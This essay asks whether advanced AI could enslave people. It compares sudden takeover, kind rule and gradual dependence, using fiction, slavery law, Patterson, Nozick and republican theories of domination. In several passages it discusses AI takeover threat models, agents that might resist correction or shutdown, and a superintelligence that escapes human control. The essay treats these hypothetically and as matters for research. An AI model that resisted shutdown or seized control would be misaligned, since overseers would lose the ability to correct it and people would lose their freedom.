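# Could advanced AI enslave humanity? Takeover and gradual dependence compared

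## What do people mean when they say AI could enslave humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, planning or recognising a face. Since the nineteenth century, novelists and later computer scientists have warned that people might end up under the power of such machines. They often describe this as slavery, a word that covers at least three different predictions. Machines might force people to work. Machines might rule people, cruelly or kindly, with or without making them work. Or people might voluntarily hand over control because it is convenient, and later find that they cannot take it back.

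Forced work is closest to the ordinary meaning of slavery. Software could direct each worker in a warehouse to a shelf through a headset, time the walk and then send the next order. Some warehouses already run more or less like this, but their workers can resign. If they lost that right, the same software would be directing forced labour.

A family dog is a better analogy for people ruled by machines. It eats well, sees a vet and does no work, but its owner decides when it goes out, where it lives and whether it has puppies. The owner isn't cruel, but the dog can do nothing if the owner's feelings change.

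Willing surrender might look like a town where almost everyone starts paying by phone. Nobody bans cash, but the bank closes its last cash machine because too few people use it, then the shops get rid of their tills, and the one resident who still prefers coins has nowhere to spend them. Every step was somebody's free choice, but no single person can undo the result.

### From Butler to Minsky

All three predictions appear in one letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published it under the name Cellarius in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. He applied Darwin's theory of evolution, then four years old, to tools. He proposed that machines descend from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, and that the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people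 keep the designs they find useful, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves. Butler expected that power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and eventually to make people the inferior race.

Most of the letter describes machines ruling people kindly. Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought they would probably live better tame than they now did wild. He was optimistic because he thought people and machines needed each other. Machines could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves without people, so they would look after people as a farmer looks after livestock. But he recognized a weakness in this argument, which was that machines already helped to make other machines, and if they ever learned to reproduce unaided, they would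 no longer need people for that. The comparison to livestock is also satirical, since Butler added, deadpan, that meat-eating had on balance made animals happier.

Towards the end he introduced the other two predictions close together. Every day, he wrote, more men were "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once. If readers objected that this was impossible, he argued, their objection proved that servitude had already begun and that people were "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". He was joking, but with a serious argument. That people cannot give up machines shows that they depend on them, but it does not show that machines control them. Humanity could not give up wheat tomorrow either, yet few people would say that wheat controls them.

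In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled rewriting and enlarging the letter in 1865, and writing a second article that treated machines from a different point of view. He used both lines of thought in the novel, which came out in 1872 and describes a country that has destroyed its advanced machines. One Erewhonian scholar points to all the people who spend their lives tending engines day and night, and concludes that machines are turning from servants into masters by steps too small to notice. Another replies that machines are extra limbs, which people maintain for their own benefit. A stoker shovelling coal fits either description. To decide between them, we would need to know whether people could stop shovelling if they wanted to, and what they would lose by stopping.

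In *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek (1920), the robots begin as the slaves. The play brought the word "robot" into English, from the Czech *robota*, the labour that a serf owed to a lord. A company called Rossum's Universal Robots mass-produces tireless artificial workers in human shape. Its manager, Domin, tells a visitor that making workers is the same as making petrol engines, so the maker leaves out whatever the work does not require, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one man, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. Of the older works, this one comes nearest to machines that force people to work, though the robots leave only one person alive to do it.

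*The Machine Stops* (1909), a story by the English novelist E. M. Forster, depicts comfortable dependence rather than revolt. People live underground, each alone in a small room where buttons bring food, music, a hot bath and conversation with thousands of friends. Vashti, the main character, finds her bed too large but has to put up with it, because beds are one size all over the world and changing that would require vast alterations to the Machine that runs everything. On a rare journey, she sees a man drop a book on a gangway. At home the floor would have raised it to him, but the gangway has no such device, so he feels the muscles of his arm and boards without the book.

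People's understanding of the Machine declines in the same way. Each year the attendants know more about their own duties and less about their neighbours', until nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface, the public accepts the change quietly. Vashti's son Kuno is nearly alone in protesting that people made the Machine to do their will and "cannot make it do our will now".

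Forster's story is mostly about surrender, but it includes more force than readers often recognize. The authorities punish dissenters by expelling them to the surface, where they can expect to die, and when Kuno escapes, mechanical worms drag him back down. Most people stay because they are comfortable, and force is used on the few who would not otherwise stay. Even so, the Machine does not plot against anyone, and the story does not require it to have a mind. Nobody seizes control. When the Machine breaks down, people die because they have lost the ability to live without it.

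Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, treated machine takeover as a real prospect. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to overtake human powers before long. He pointed out that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. But cleverer people do not automatically govern less clever ones; they need an office, money, weapons or followers. A machine would need some equivalent, and anyone who forecasts a takeover has to explain where it would come from.

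The journalist Brad Darrach interviewed Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, for a 1970 *Life* article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an ordinary person within eight years at most, but none appeared in that time. The article is also the source of Minsky's best-known remark, which followed a warning that people might never regain control once computers had it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Keeping pets lacks the mutual need in Butler's picture of domestication. A farmer has to keep sheep alive to get wool, whereas a pet's safety depends on its owner's affection. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from Minsky's remark and argues that even a kind owner's pet is unfree.

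### The terms in current use

Butler used "machines" for everything from the lever to the steamship. The present debate is mostly about advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed people at most mental work and can act on their own over long tasks. Superintelligence is a stronger term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by Sparrow, defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. Turing's machines would meet that definition once they surpassed human abilities. Forster's Machine might not, and one reason to keep the terms separate is that people can lose control to a system that isn't brilliant.

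An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without asking a person to approve each step. A chatbot answers a question about train times, while an agent might compare the trains, book a seat and rebook if the train is cancelled. Because an agent acts on the world directly, its mistakes, or actions that differ from what someone wanted, can take effect before anyone checks them.

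An AI is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what its developers or users intend. Otherwise it is misaligned, which does not require malice. For example, an agent told to cut a company's phone bill might disconnect the customer helpline. Alignment also leaves open the political question of whose interests an AI should serve, since one that faithfully serves its owner may do so against everybody else.

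Two further terms describe ways people might lose control. Takeover means that AI systems gain decisive control against people's will, by force, deceit or both. Writers usually picture it as sudden. Gradual disempowerment means that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, without any seizure of power. Čapek's play depicts a takeover, while Forster's story is closer to gradual disempowerment, although his Machine has already replaced almost everyone when the story opens.

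People depend on a system when doing without it would be very difficult or impossible. Dependence comes in degrees, and most of it is harmless. City dwellers depend on water mains but seldom feel oppressed by them, partly because they can complain to the water company, vote for the people who regulate it and understand roughly what it does. Dependence turns into loss of control when people can no longer correct the thing they depend on. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", Vashti can complain only to a committee that forwards her complaints "in its turn" and refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained.

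### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents in autumn 2026 can write, test and repair software, search the web, operate other programs and work on a task for hours with little supervision. Developers can also run many of them together as a "swarm", in which agents divide up the work and exchange messages. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that a swarm could become capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months if developers did not put more work into safeguards. The warning, which appears in the Associated Press' *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026), deserves attention because Amodei has a close view of unreleased systems and a commercial interest in selling them. But it is a conditional forecast about control of a computer network. Such control would give an AI enormous leverage over people, but to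 rule them it would have to use that leverage and keep it while people tried to shut it down.

Agents also still rely on people for chips, electricity and repairs, as Butler's steam engines relied on stokers. This leads the writer and biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) to suggest wryly, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, that a superintelligence would not need to enslave people who already do its work so eagerly.

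### What would count as evidence

Anyone who predicts that AI will force people to work has to show that an advanced AI would have a reason to use human labour. That depends partly on whether people could do any of the work more cheaply than robots, once the expense of feeding and guarding the people is counted. The prediction also requires somebody or something able to stop people from leaving. Today's warehouse software is weak evidence on both points. It can direct human work minute by minute, but a company chose it, profits from it and can switch it off.

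The argument that machines could rule people depends on whether AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, whether they resist correction when they do, and whether they could hold power against organised human opposition. It does not require the systems to need human labour. Researchers can already test parts of the argument, for instance by giving an agent a goal, ordering it to stop and recording what it does. Evidence that a system treats people well is relevant to how bad its rule would be, but does not establish whether people could end that rule.

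The evidence on willing surrender is mostly about people. It includes which skills they lose when a machine does the work, how hard it is for a hospital or ministry to return to older methods, and whether those who try succeed. Willing surrender could happen even with an AI that is obedient, limited and perfectly well aligned.

Because the predictions rest on different facts, evidence against one may leave another unaffected or even strengthen it. Cheap, capable robots would make forced human labour pointless, but they would also make rule by machines more dangerous by removing the mutual need that gave Butler hope of kind treatment. A tested, reliable off switch would make takeover much less likely, but would offer much less protection against dependence if hospitals, banks and power stations could not run after someone pressed it.

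## What would count as slavery?

In everyday speech, people call many unpleasant arrangements slavery. Lawyers use the word more carefully, because somebody can go to prison for it. Sociologists have tried to work out what slaves in very different societies had in common. Their definitions leave room for doubt on points that matter for AI, such as whether a slave has to work and whether a slaveholder has to be human.

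### What the law requires

The 1926 Slavery Convention, a League of Nations treaty, defines slavery as "the status or condition of a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The owner of a cart can use it, lend it, sell it, leave it to an heir or destroy it, and anyone who does the equivalent to a human being is exercising those powers. The lawyer Jean Allain explains in *Slavery Convention* (2017) that "status" refers to a person's legal position and "condition" to what actually happens to them. He reports that international courts now agree that a person can be a slave without anyone holding legal title.

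That left the question of how much control is enough. In 2012 the Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of lawyers, historians and campaigners, answered it in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery*. The guidelines require control that significantly deprives a person of liberty, together with an intent to exploit that person through use, management, profit, transfer or disposal. The core of this definition is possession, which means controlling a person as one might control a thing, for a period whose end the person cannot know. A captor can do this without chains, for example by keeping someone's passport or cutting off their access to the police and the courts. But the guidelines exclude employers who make legitimate decisions about managing their workers, such as when the working day starts.

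Judges have had to apply the definition to real captives. In *Kunarac et al* (2002), the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) upheld convictions for enslavement during the Bosnian war. Dragoljub Kunarac and another soldier had kept two women in an abandoned house for about six months, where, the ICTY found, the men raped them and treated them as property. The judges approved a list of signs that a court should look for:

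- control of a person's movement, surroundings, mind or sexuality
- measures to prevent escape
- force, or the threat of it
- cruel treatment
- forced labour
- a claim to exclusive control
- the length of time involved

They also ruled that prosecutors need not prove that the victim refused consent, and that slavery has no minimum duration. But the accused must have exercised the powers of ownership intentionally.

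The same judgment repeats a passage from the 1947 Nuremberg trial of Oswald Pohl, the SS officer in charge of concentration camp labour. Slaves might be well fed and comfortably housed, the judges wrote, but "There is no such thing as benevolent slavery." By that reasoning, an AI that made people work could not use its kindness as a defence. The passage is less help with people who are not made to work, because the judges described slavery without cruelty as compulsory unpaid labour. Captivity alone is not enough, or every prisoner would be a slave. According to the Case Matrix Network, which collects such rulings, one trial chamber held that imprisonment, however long, did not amount to sexual slavery without other evidence of ownership.

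Forced labour is a wider category than slavery. The International Labour Organisation's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines it as work that someone exacts "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not offered to do it voluntarily. The convention exempts military conscription, normal civic duties, work in emergencies such as floods, and convict labour under public supervision. Villagers who mend a private company's road because an official threatens to fine them are doing forced labour, but the official does not possess them if they go home every evening to their own houses and families. The law also recognises several conditions between forced labour and slavery, including debt bondage and serfdom. A serf has to live and work on somebody else's land and cannot change that status.

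### Slavery as social death

In *Slavery and Social Death*, the sociologist Orlando Patterson (1982) compared slaveholding societies from ancient Greece to the American South. He defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons", with no mention of property. He later helped write the 2012 guidelines, but his own definition is stricter than theirs.

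Slavery involved violence from the start, since it typically began as a substitute for death, often in war. Patterson, drawing on the historian Elisabeth Welskopf, also points out that a worker who loses a job is still a worker, whereas a freed slave is no longer a slave, so most slaveholding societies had to keep enslaving free people by force.

Natal alienation means that a slave has no recognised claim on parents, children or ancestors. Slave couples lived together and loved their children, but a master could sell any of them separately. Peter Clifton, a former slave from South Carolina, remembered men living in constant fear of such sales, though he had never known their master to make one. Patterson argues that this loss of family claims, rather than the master's total power, explains why slavery passed from parent to child. Debt-servants could also spend their whole lives under a master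 who was free to sell them, yet their children almost never inherited their status.

The third element, dishonour, means that slaves had no standing of their own to defend. It is the most doubtful part of the definition. The encyclopedia article *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* treats it as a consequence of slavery, on the grounds that people in every hierarchy look down on those at the bottom.

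The historian Vincent Brown's *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* challenges the phrase "social death". It describes the death of a much-admired woman aboard the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786. There was an uproar when the crew forced the other captive women below decks before they could see her body go into the sea. People who were socially dead would hardly have cared. Patterson accepts that slaves formed strong bonds with one another, but he argues that masters and the law refused to treat those bonds as binding. The crew's behaviour fits his argument.

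Patterson's most useful finding for thinking about AI is that the masters in many slaveholding societies were not interested in what their slaves produced. In parts of the Islamic world, slaves produced nothing and lived at their masters' expense. Some masters kept slaves purely for the honour of having them. On this account, an AI that didn't need human labour could still keep slaves.

### Nozick's "Tale of the Slave"

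The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Tale of the Slave*, asked readers to imagine themselves as a slave whose life improves in stages:

1. Your master is brutal. He beats you when he feels like it and calls you out in the middle of the night.
2. He becomes kinder, beats you only for breaking stated rules, and gives you some free time.
3. He has a group of slaves and shares things out among them according to need, merit and so on.
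4. He requires only three days' work a week and leaves you the other four.
5. He lets you take a paid job in the city, provided that you send him three-sevenths of your wages. He can still change that share, call you back in an emergency, and forbid risky activities such as mountain climbing and smoking.
6. He lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how much of everybody's earnings to take and what to forbid. You have no vote.
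7. You may join their discussions and try to persuade them before they vote.
8. They promise to count your vote if theirs are tied, which has never happened.
9. They count your vote along with the rest. It still makes no difference unless there is a tie.

Nozick then asks at which step you stopped being a slave. The first stage is plainly slavery and the last looks a lot like democracy, but no single step seems large enough to turn one into the other. Nozick remarks that when the others get the vote, you may have only exchanged one master for a master with 10,000 heads. The Fraser Institute's *Redistribution and the Growth of the State* (2023) gives the libertarian reading, in which the tale is an attack on taxation and majority rule because a majority can violate a person's rights as easily as a slaveholder can.

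The economist J. Bradford DeLong, quoted in the blog post *More Rebuttal to "Tale of the Slave" / Sorites Paradox* (2006), replies that Nozick wrongly assumes a sharp line between slavery and freedom. He adds that American government is far from the last stage, pure majority rule. The post compares the first point to an ancient puzzle, the sorites. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Heaps and single grains are different even though we can't say which grain made the difference.

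Another blog post, *A Heap of Slavery* (2008), defends Nozick. It argues that while each grain added to a pile makes it a little more like a heap, Nozick's point is that no step makes the slave's life any more like freedom, because slavery does not depend on how kindly the master behaves. This is convincing for the early steps, which change only the slave's treatment, but much less so for the later ones, which transfer the master's power to a group and finally give the slave an equal share in it.

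The tale also leaves out most of what a court would ask about, including whether you can leave, whether the voters can sell you, and who has a claim on your children. If the voters can send someone to bring you back from the city, you are still a slave, even though you can vote, but if you can move away for good and a judge would stop them from selling you, you are closer to a taxpayer. Nozick could answer that emigrants only exchange one tax collector for another, but a slave whose master can call him back from the city would still gain a great deal from being free to leave.

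An AI could take people a long way through these stages without giving up any power. Nozick notes that a single master might let a slave decide any question the master was completely indifferent to. A superintelligence might be indifferent to most of what people care about, including what they eat, whom they marry and who becomes mayor. People could spend their whole lives making choices it respected, and find out how much power they had only when they wanted something it opposed.

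### Could an AI be a slaveholder?

The 1926 definition requires the slave to be a person but sets no such requirement for the master. Legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, therefore matters more to whether an AI could be a slave than to whether it could be a master. *Legal Personhood The Thirteenth Amendment* applies the same definition to whether an AI could be a slave. An AI master would not need legal title, because human masters no longer have it either.

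Legal personality could still be useful to an AI that wanted to rent buildings or pay guards. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, reports the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone in the United States could give a computer system legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks American law may eventually grant AI some form of legal personality by analogy with business corporations. Neither route would give an AI the right to own people, because nobody has that right under the law.

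Temples that formally owned slaves are a partial precedent for a master that is not human. Patterson mentions such cases but sets them aside because a particular person always exercised the master's power on the temple's behalf. An AI agent might not need a human to act for it because, unlike a temple, it could give orders and notice that a slave had run away.

Intention is the harder requirement. Its purpose is to exclude accidents. A jammed lift controls people's movements, but it doesn't enslave them. An AI that ran a labour camp, by contrast, would close any gap that somebody found in the fence, and it might cut the workers' food if they slowed down. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that behaves like this has real intentions or only acts as if it had them.

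Under the ICTY's ruling, prosecutors must prove the accused's intention, so a court could decide that the captives were slaves and still have nobody to convict. The 2012 guidelines are stricter, because they make the intent to exploit part of slavery itself. Read literally, they could mean that one group of people were slaves and another group doing the same work behind the same fence were not, depending on the warden's mental state. That seems a good reason to accept purposeful control as sufficient. If people had set the AI to run the camp, they would be the obvious slaveholders, and the AI would be more like their overseer.

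### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five situations, on the assumption that purposeful control by an AI can count.

| Situation | Slavery in law? | Forced labour? | Slavery on Patterson's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI forces people to work | Yes, if its control amounts to possession | Yes | Yes, if it also cuts their family ties and denies them any standing |
| An AI keeps people in comfort | Unclear | No | Possibly |
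| Software directs and dismisses a worker | No | No | No |
| A citizen cannot contest an automated decision | No | No | No |
| A person cannot manage a day without a phone | No | No | No |

If an AI makes people work under threat of a penalty and they did not volunteer, that is clearly forced labour. Whether it is also slavery depends on how far the AI's control extends. If the AI demanded one day's work a week and otherwise left people alone, they would resemble the villagers mending the road. If it also decided where they lived, stopped them leaving and could hand them over to another system, they would be slaves.

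The comfortable captives are the hardest case. The AI controls them but may not be exploiting them. If it confines people because its developers told it to keep them safe, they are more like prisoners or patients than slaves. But the owner of the family dog also decides whether it has puppies and could give it away. An AI that bred people, moved them between keepers or disposed of those it no longer wanted would likewise be exercising powers of ownership, even if it fed them well. Patterson's account of slavery would also require lasting force and the loss of family claims, but not work.

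The worker with a software manager is not a slave, and the dismissal is evidence of that, because slaveholders go to great lengths to keep the people they enslave. The job may still be exhausting and the dismissal unfair or illegal. The conclusion would change if the employer held the worker's passport or threatened to have the worker arrested for quitting.

Suppose a computer stops a woman's disability benefit and no official will hear her appeal. Like a slave, she has lost access to a legal remedy. The guidelines count blocked access to legal processes as a possible sign of possession, and the ICTY judges held that enslavement always involves "some destruction of the juridical personality". But the judges added that such destruction amounts to enslavement only when it results from someone exercising powers of ownership. Nobody is using this woman or preventing her from moving away, so the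 injustice she has suffered is not slavery.

Nobody possesses the phone user, so she isn't a slave. The phone company profits from her habit, but if she threw the phone away, nobody would force her to go back to it. Her choice to buy the phone can't be the reason she isn't a slave, because prosecutors do not have to prove a slave's lack of consent.

### The objection to the metaphor

Butler called people slaves to machines in 1863, and writers still describe dependence this way. One objection is that "slavery" stops meaning anything if it covers every kind of dependence. Something similar happened at the United Nations, where, as Allain recounts, the work of a group on "contemporary forms of slavery" came to include honour killings, street children and incest between 1974 and 2006. Grouping these issues together obscured the legal definitions so much that the treaties nearly fell out of use.

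The other objection is that the comparison slights people who really were slaves. Their position was nothing like that of someone who has trouble putting down a phone. Patterson quotes a Mr. Reed, a former slave interviewed in about 1930. Reed's older sister had broken a clock while playing with it. Their master tied her up in the yard and whipped her while her parents and the other children stood there, unable to help.

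A defender of the looser use can reply that strict definitions have drawbacks too. Global Policy's *What Counts as Slavery Today?* raises the possibility that they help abusers, who can point out that their conduct is not technically slavery. The defender can also cite the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), whose *Domination and Subordination* draws on the Roman idea that a slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed. On this view, any degree of domination, meaning subjection to another's power to interfere at will, takes away some freedom. Slavery is then the far end of a scale, where people lose almost all their freedom, and the woman who cannot appeal against the computer's decision has lost a little of hers.

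This reply works better for her than for the phone user, who may have lost control of her evenings without anyone else gaining power over her. And it shows only that some dependent people have something in common with slaves. "Domination" and "dependence" describe their situation without implying that it has the other features of slavery.

The choice of word also affects what people think should be done. Calling people slaves suggests that they need someone to end their master's power and free them, but in Forster's story, opening the doors would kill most of the people inside.

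## Can people be unfree under a kind AI, or by their own choice?

People can be unfree without being legally enslaved. This is easy to see if someone mistreats them. It is harder to see if an AI rules them kindly and lets them do almost anything they like, or if a woman willingly hands her decisions to an AI and is happy with the results. Nobody complains in either case, so anyone who thinks these people are unfree has to explain what they have lost.

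### The kind master

Sparrow thinks that people under a kind superintelligence would have lost their freedom altogether. He relies on the definition of domination in Pettit's book *Republicanism* (1997), which says that one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

Interference covers more than force. Pettit includes removing one of a person's options, replacing it with another, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An AI could keep someone out of a job by keeping the advertisement off her screen.

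Interference is arbitrary when whoever interferes can do as they please, without having to respect the interests or opinions of the person affected. Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". The philosopher Thomas Simpson (2017) explains the idea with a drinks cabinet in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key and make him promise to wait 24 hours before returning it whenever you ask. He restricts your drinking on your terms, so he does not dominate you, but he would if he made you wait because he had decided it was good for you.

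The choices that matter most to Pettit are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and choosing one's company. Sparrow's argument applies the definition in five steps:

1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice.
3. People could not stop it, because it would be clever enough to defeat their attempts to limit its power.
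4. A friendly superintelligence would have the same power, so it would dominate people too.
5. People are not free if another agent dominates them.

Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not save human freedom, and that we have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. He also calls people living under a friendly superintelligence slaves. His argument does not require this, since domination need not amount to slavery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. However, power over nearly all of people's choices would come close to slavery.

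The argument depends mostly on the claim that people could not stop a superintelligence. Governments also interfere with people, by taxing and imprisoning them, but Sparrow follows Pettit in thinking that a democratic government need not dominate its citizens, because they can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow agrees that AI can be useful in this way, but he thinks being consulted is not enough. The AI would still have unchecked power over people, like a king who reads every petition. If people could reliably switch a superintelligence off, the argument would not apply to it, and Sparrow himself calls its ability to escape control "an article of faith" among those who write about superintelligence.

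Pettit's "eyeball test" is a rough check on whether people have enough protection from one another's power. They pass if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A cleaner and a millionaire can pass if the courts would protect the cleaner. Sparrow argues that nobody could pass with a superintelligence, because people would have every reason to pander to it, much as cats and dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

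Feelings are a poor guide to whether people pass the test, though Sparrow treats it partly as a matter of how they feel. Pettit points out that a timid person may fear someone who has no power over her, a defiant person may not fear someone who does, and people sometimes learn only afterwards that they were in another's power. So people could feel completely at ease with a friendly superintelligence and still fail the test.

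### An AI that could never want to harm us

Some researchers hope to build an AI that would never want to act against people. Sparrow replies that people would still be unfree if the AI could harm them should its wishes change, so its design would have to make it impossible for it ever to want to harm them.

Pettit's theory seems to allow for this. Simpson notes that Pettit counts an inner obstacle as a real check if it is disabling, like a phobia. For example, a man who faints at the sight of blood is less likely to stab someone than a man who has merely decided not to. An AI that was incapable of hostile wishes would be like the man who faints.

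Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with such a limit would be a genuine agent. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck answers the second doubt by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents. Sparrow's more serious worry is that an AI with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of what is good for people. For example, an AI hard-wired in 1850 to protect family life might still return runaway wives to their husbands today.

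### Does unused power matter?

Many philosophers think that freedom is the absence of interference, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. On this view, a superintelligence that leaves you alone has not made you any less free. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, replies with the example of someone who constantly praises a bad-tempered spouse to prevent an outburst. The spouse has not interfered, but is obviously in control. Hamilton sees something similar online when a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window, in case ads for rings appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise.

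Defenders of negative liberty can explain these examples without changing their definition. They would say the spouse and the advertisements are real threats because interference is likely, and that people would lose almost no freedom if a superintelligence were almost certain never to interfere. Pettit agrees that the likelihood of interference matters, but he thinks people in someone's power have a further complaint, however unlikely that person is to use that power.

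With AI, this disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to. To be almost certain that a superintelligence would never interfere, people would need to know how it behaved when nobody could stop it. They could not find that out safely in advance, because in any safe test somebody could still stop it. If they predicted wrongly, they could not correct the mistake.

Simpson objects that if unused power is enough for domination, everyone dominates everyone. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, although none could do it alone. A republican (someone who shares Pettit's view of freedom) cannot say that their kindness makes the slave free. But the rest of us are in much the same position. The other customers in a café could join forces and throw you out, and the police who might protect you could gang up on you too. Simpson concludes that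 nobody can have republican freedom, including kings and generals. If he is right, a friendly superintelligence could not take republican freedom away from us, because nobody has ever had it.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, answer with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours would like to attack her but could do it only together. They do not have the power to attack her until each knows that the other is willing and they have some plan for meeting. They might acquire that power, but asking around for an accomplice is risky in a decent society. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells a Black customer to leave, the others will back him up, so they dominate that customer even if they never say anything.

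This is a good answer, although it leaves open how much protection people need. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen argues that republican freedom is too vague on that point for anyone to be sure it is possible. But the answer doesn't make a superintelligence any less threatening, because a single one would not need an accomplice. A thousand copies of a weaker AI might need one another's help, but they could find out who was willing and agree on a plan in a few seconds.

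A narrower definition of domination would not help either. Icardi's *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* defends the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's view that the ability to interfere counts as domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality of power. That excludes the café customers who might join forces on a whim, but it would include a superintelligence.

According to Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person and can exist only between individual humans. On this theory, people could not be subordinate to an AI, however powerful it was. But Kolodny accepts that they may still have reason to object to being subject to an alien power.

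### Can something without a will be a master?

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. Replacing officials with software might make people freer. A hungry or prejudiced clerk may turn down an application he would otherwise have approved, while a program applies the same rule every time. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions. Otherwise the algorithm may just carry out the will of the people who made it.

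The argument works well for a loan formula and less well for an AI agent. Pettit, writing about groups such as town councils and teams of lifeguards, counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances change, guided by some representation of its surroundings. An AI that rebooks a cancelled train meets this standard in a small way, and a superintelligence would meet it far better than any council. Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power. A loan formula isn't aware of anything, but an AI that planned its way around human objections would need some representation of what it could do to the people objecting.

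People controlled by a machine would be no freer if the machine had no will. Perhaps their master is whoever sets the AI's rules, as *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues about AI systems that impose values on their users. Or perhaps they have no master, in which case they are subject to a power and have nobody to complain to.

### Would a kind master be so bad?

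Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he doubts that this would be so terrible. He points out that Sparrow's argument applies equally to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that God does not exist, which many people, including some nonbelievers, would find hard to accept.

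Luck then imagines that future humans, corrupted by luxury, set out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. A superintelligence that could not act against human interests would let them do it. Luck prefers one that could, because it might stop them. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with a good and wise agent stepping in when that would be right. He compares this to parents' power over their children, which the philosopher Anca Gheaus defends on the grounds that children cannot be raised well without it.

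The aliens are Luck's best argument. Republicans also want someone to restrain murderers, but they rely on a government that citizens control, and that control doesn't help aliens who cannot vote. The parallel with parents is much weaker, because children grow up, and until they do, a court can take them away from a cruel parent. The parallel with God overlooks that a developer would have to make an AI good and then find out whether it had worked, whereas God is perfectly good by definition. Someone who hopes that God exists is also not deciding for everyone else whether to create him. Luck himself says that he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

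Some people would be happy to take the risk. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying in 2015, "We want to be the family pet". In his Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Matt Jones (2026) asks which pet people would want to be. People living like pet dogs would have their groceries ordered automatically and their illnesses treated before symptoms appeared. Reptiles make choices within limits designed by somebody else. Birds are safe, but their cages are too small for their abilities. Fish live in a completely artificial world and stay healthy only as long as the equipment works.

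Jones presents the cat as more independent than the dog, since it can ignore people and go out hunting at night. But the cat leaves through a flap that its owner fitted and can lock. By Pettit's standard, it is no freer than the dog, although it has a much better time. To keep the freedom that Jones values, people, rather than the AI, would need to control any limits on it.

Jones is especially interested in how wolves became dogs. In his account, some wolves lingered near campfires for warmth and scraps, and over many generations their descendants became tame without anyone forcing them. His later lecture *Taming AI* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar change in drivers, who become supervisors of self-driving cars and eventually passengers who have stopped paying attention. He predicts that people will give AI control by no longer noticing what it does. But unlike the wolves, who never decided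 to become dogs, a person can decide to rely on an AI and can say that she is glad she did.

### The contented dependant

Suppose Nadia, a freelance illustrator, starts using an AI assistant to send invoices. After five years, it chooses which commissions she takes, suggests who she should see at the weekend, answers her invitations and writes her a summary of the news every morning. She earns more and worries less than she used to. She hasn't arranged to see anyone without its help for a year, and she says she has never been happier.

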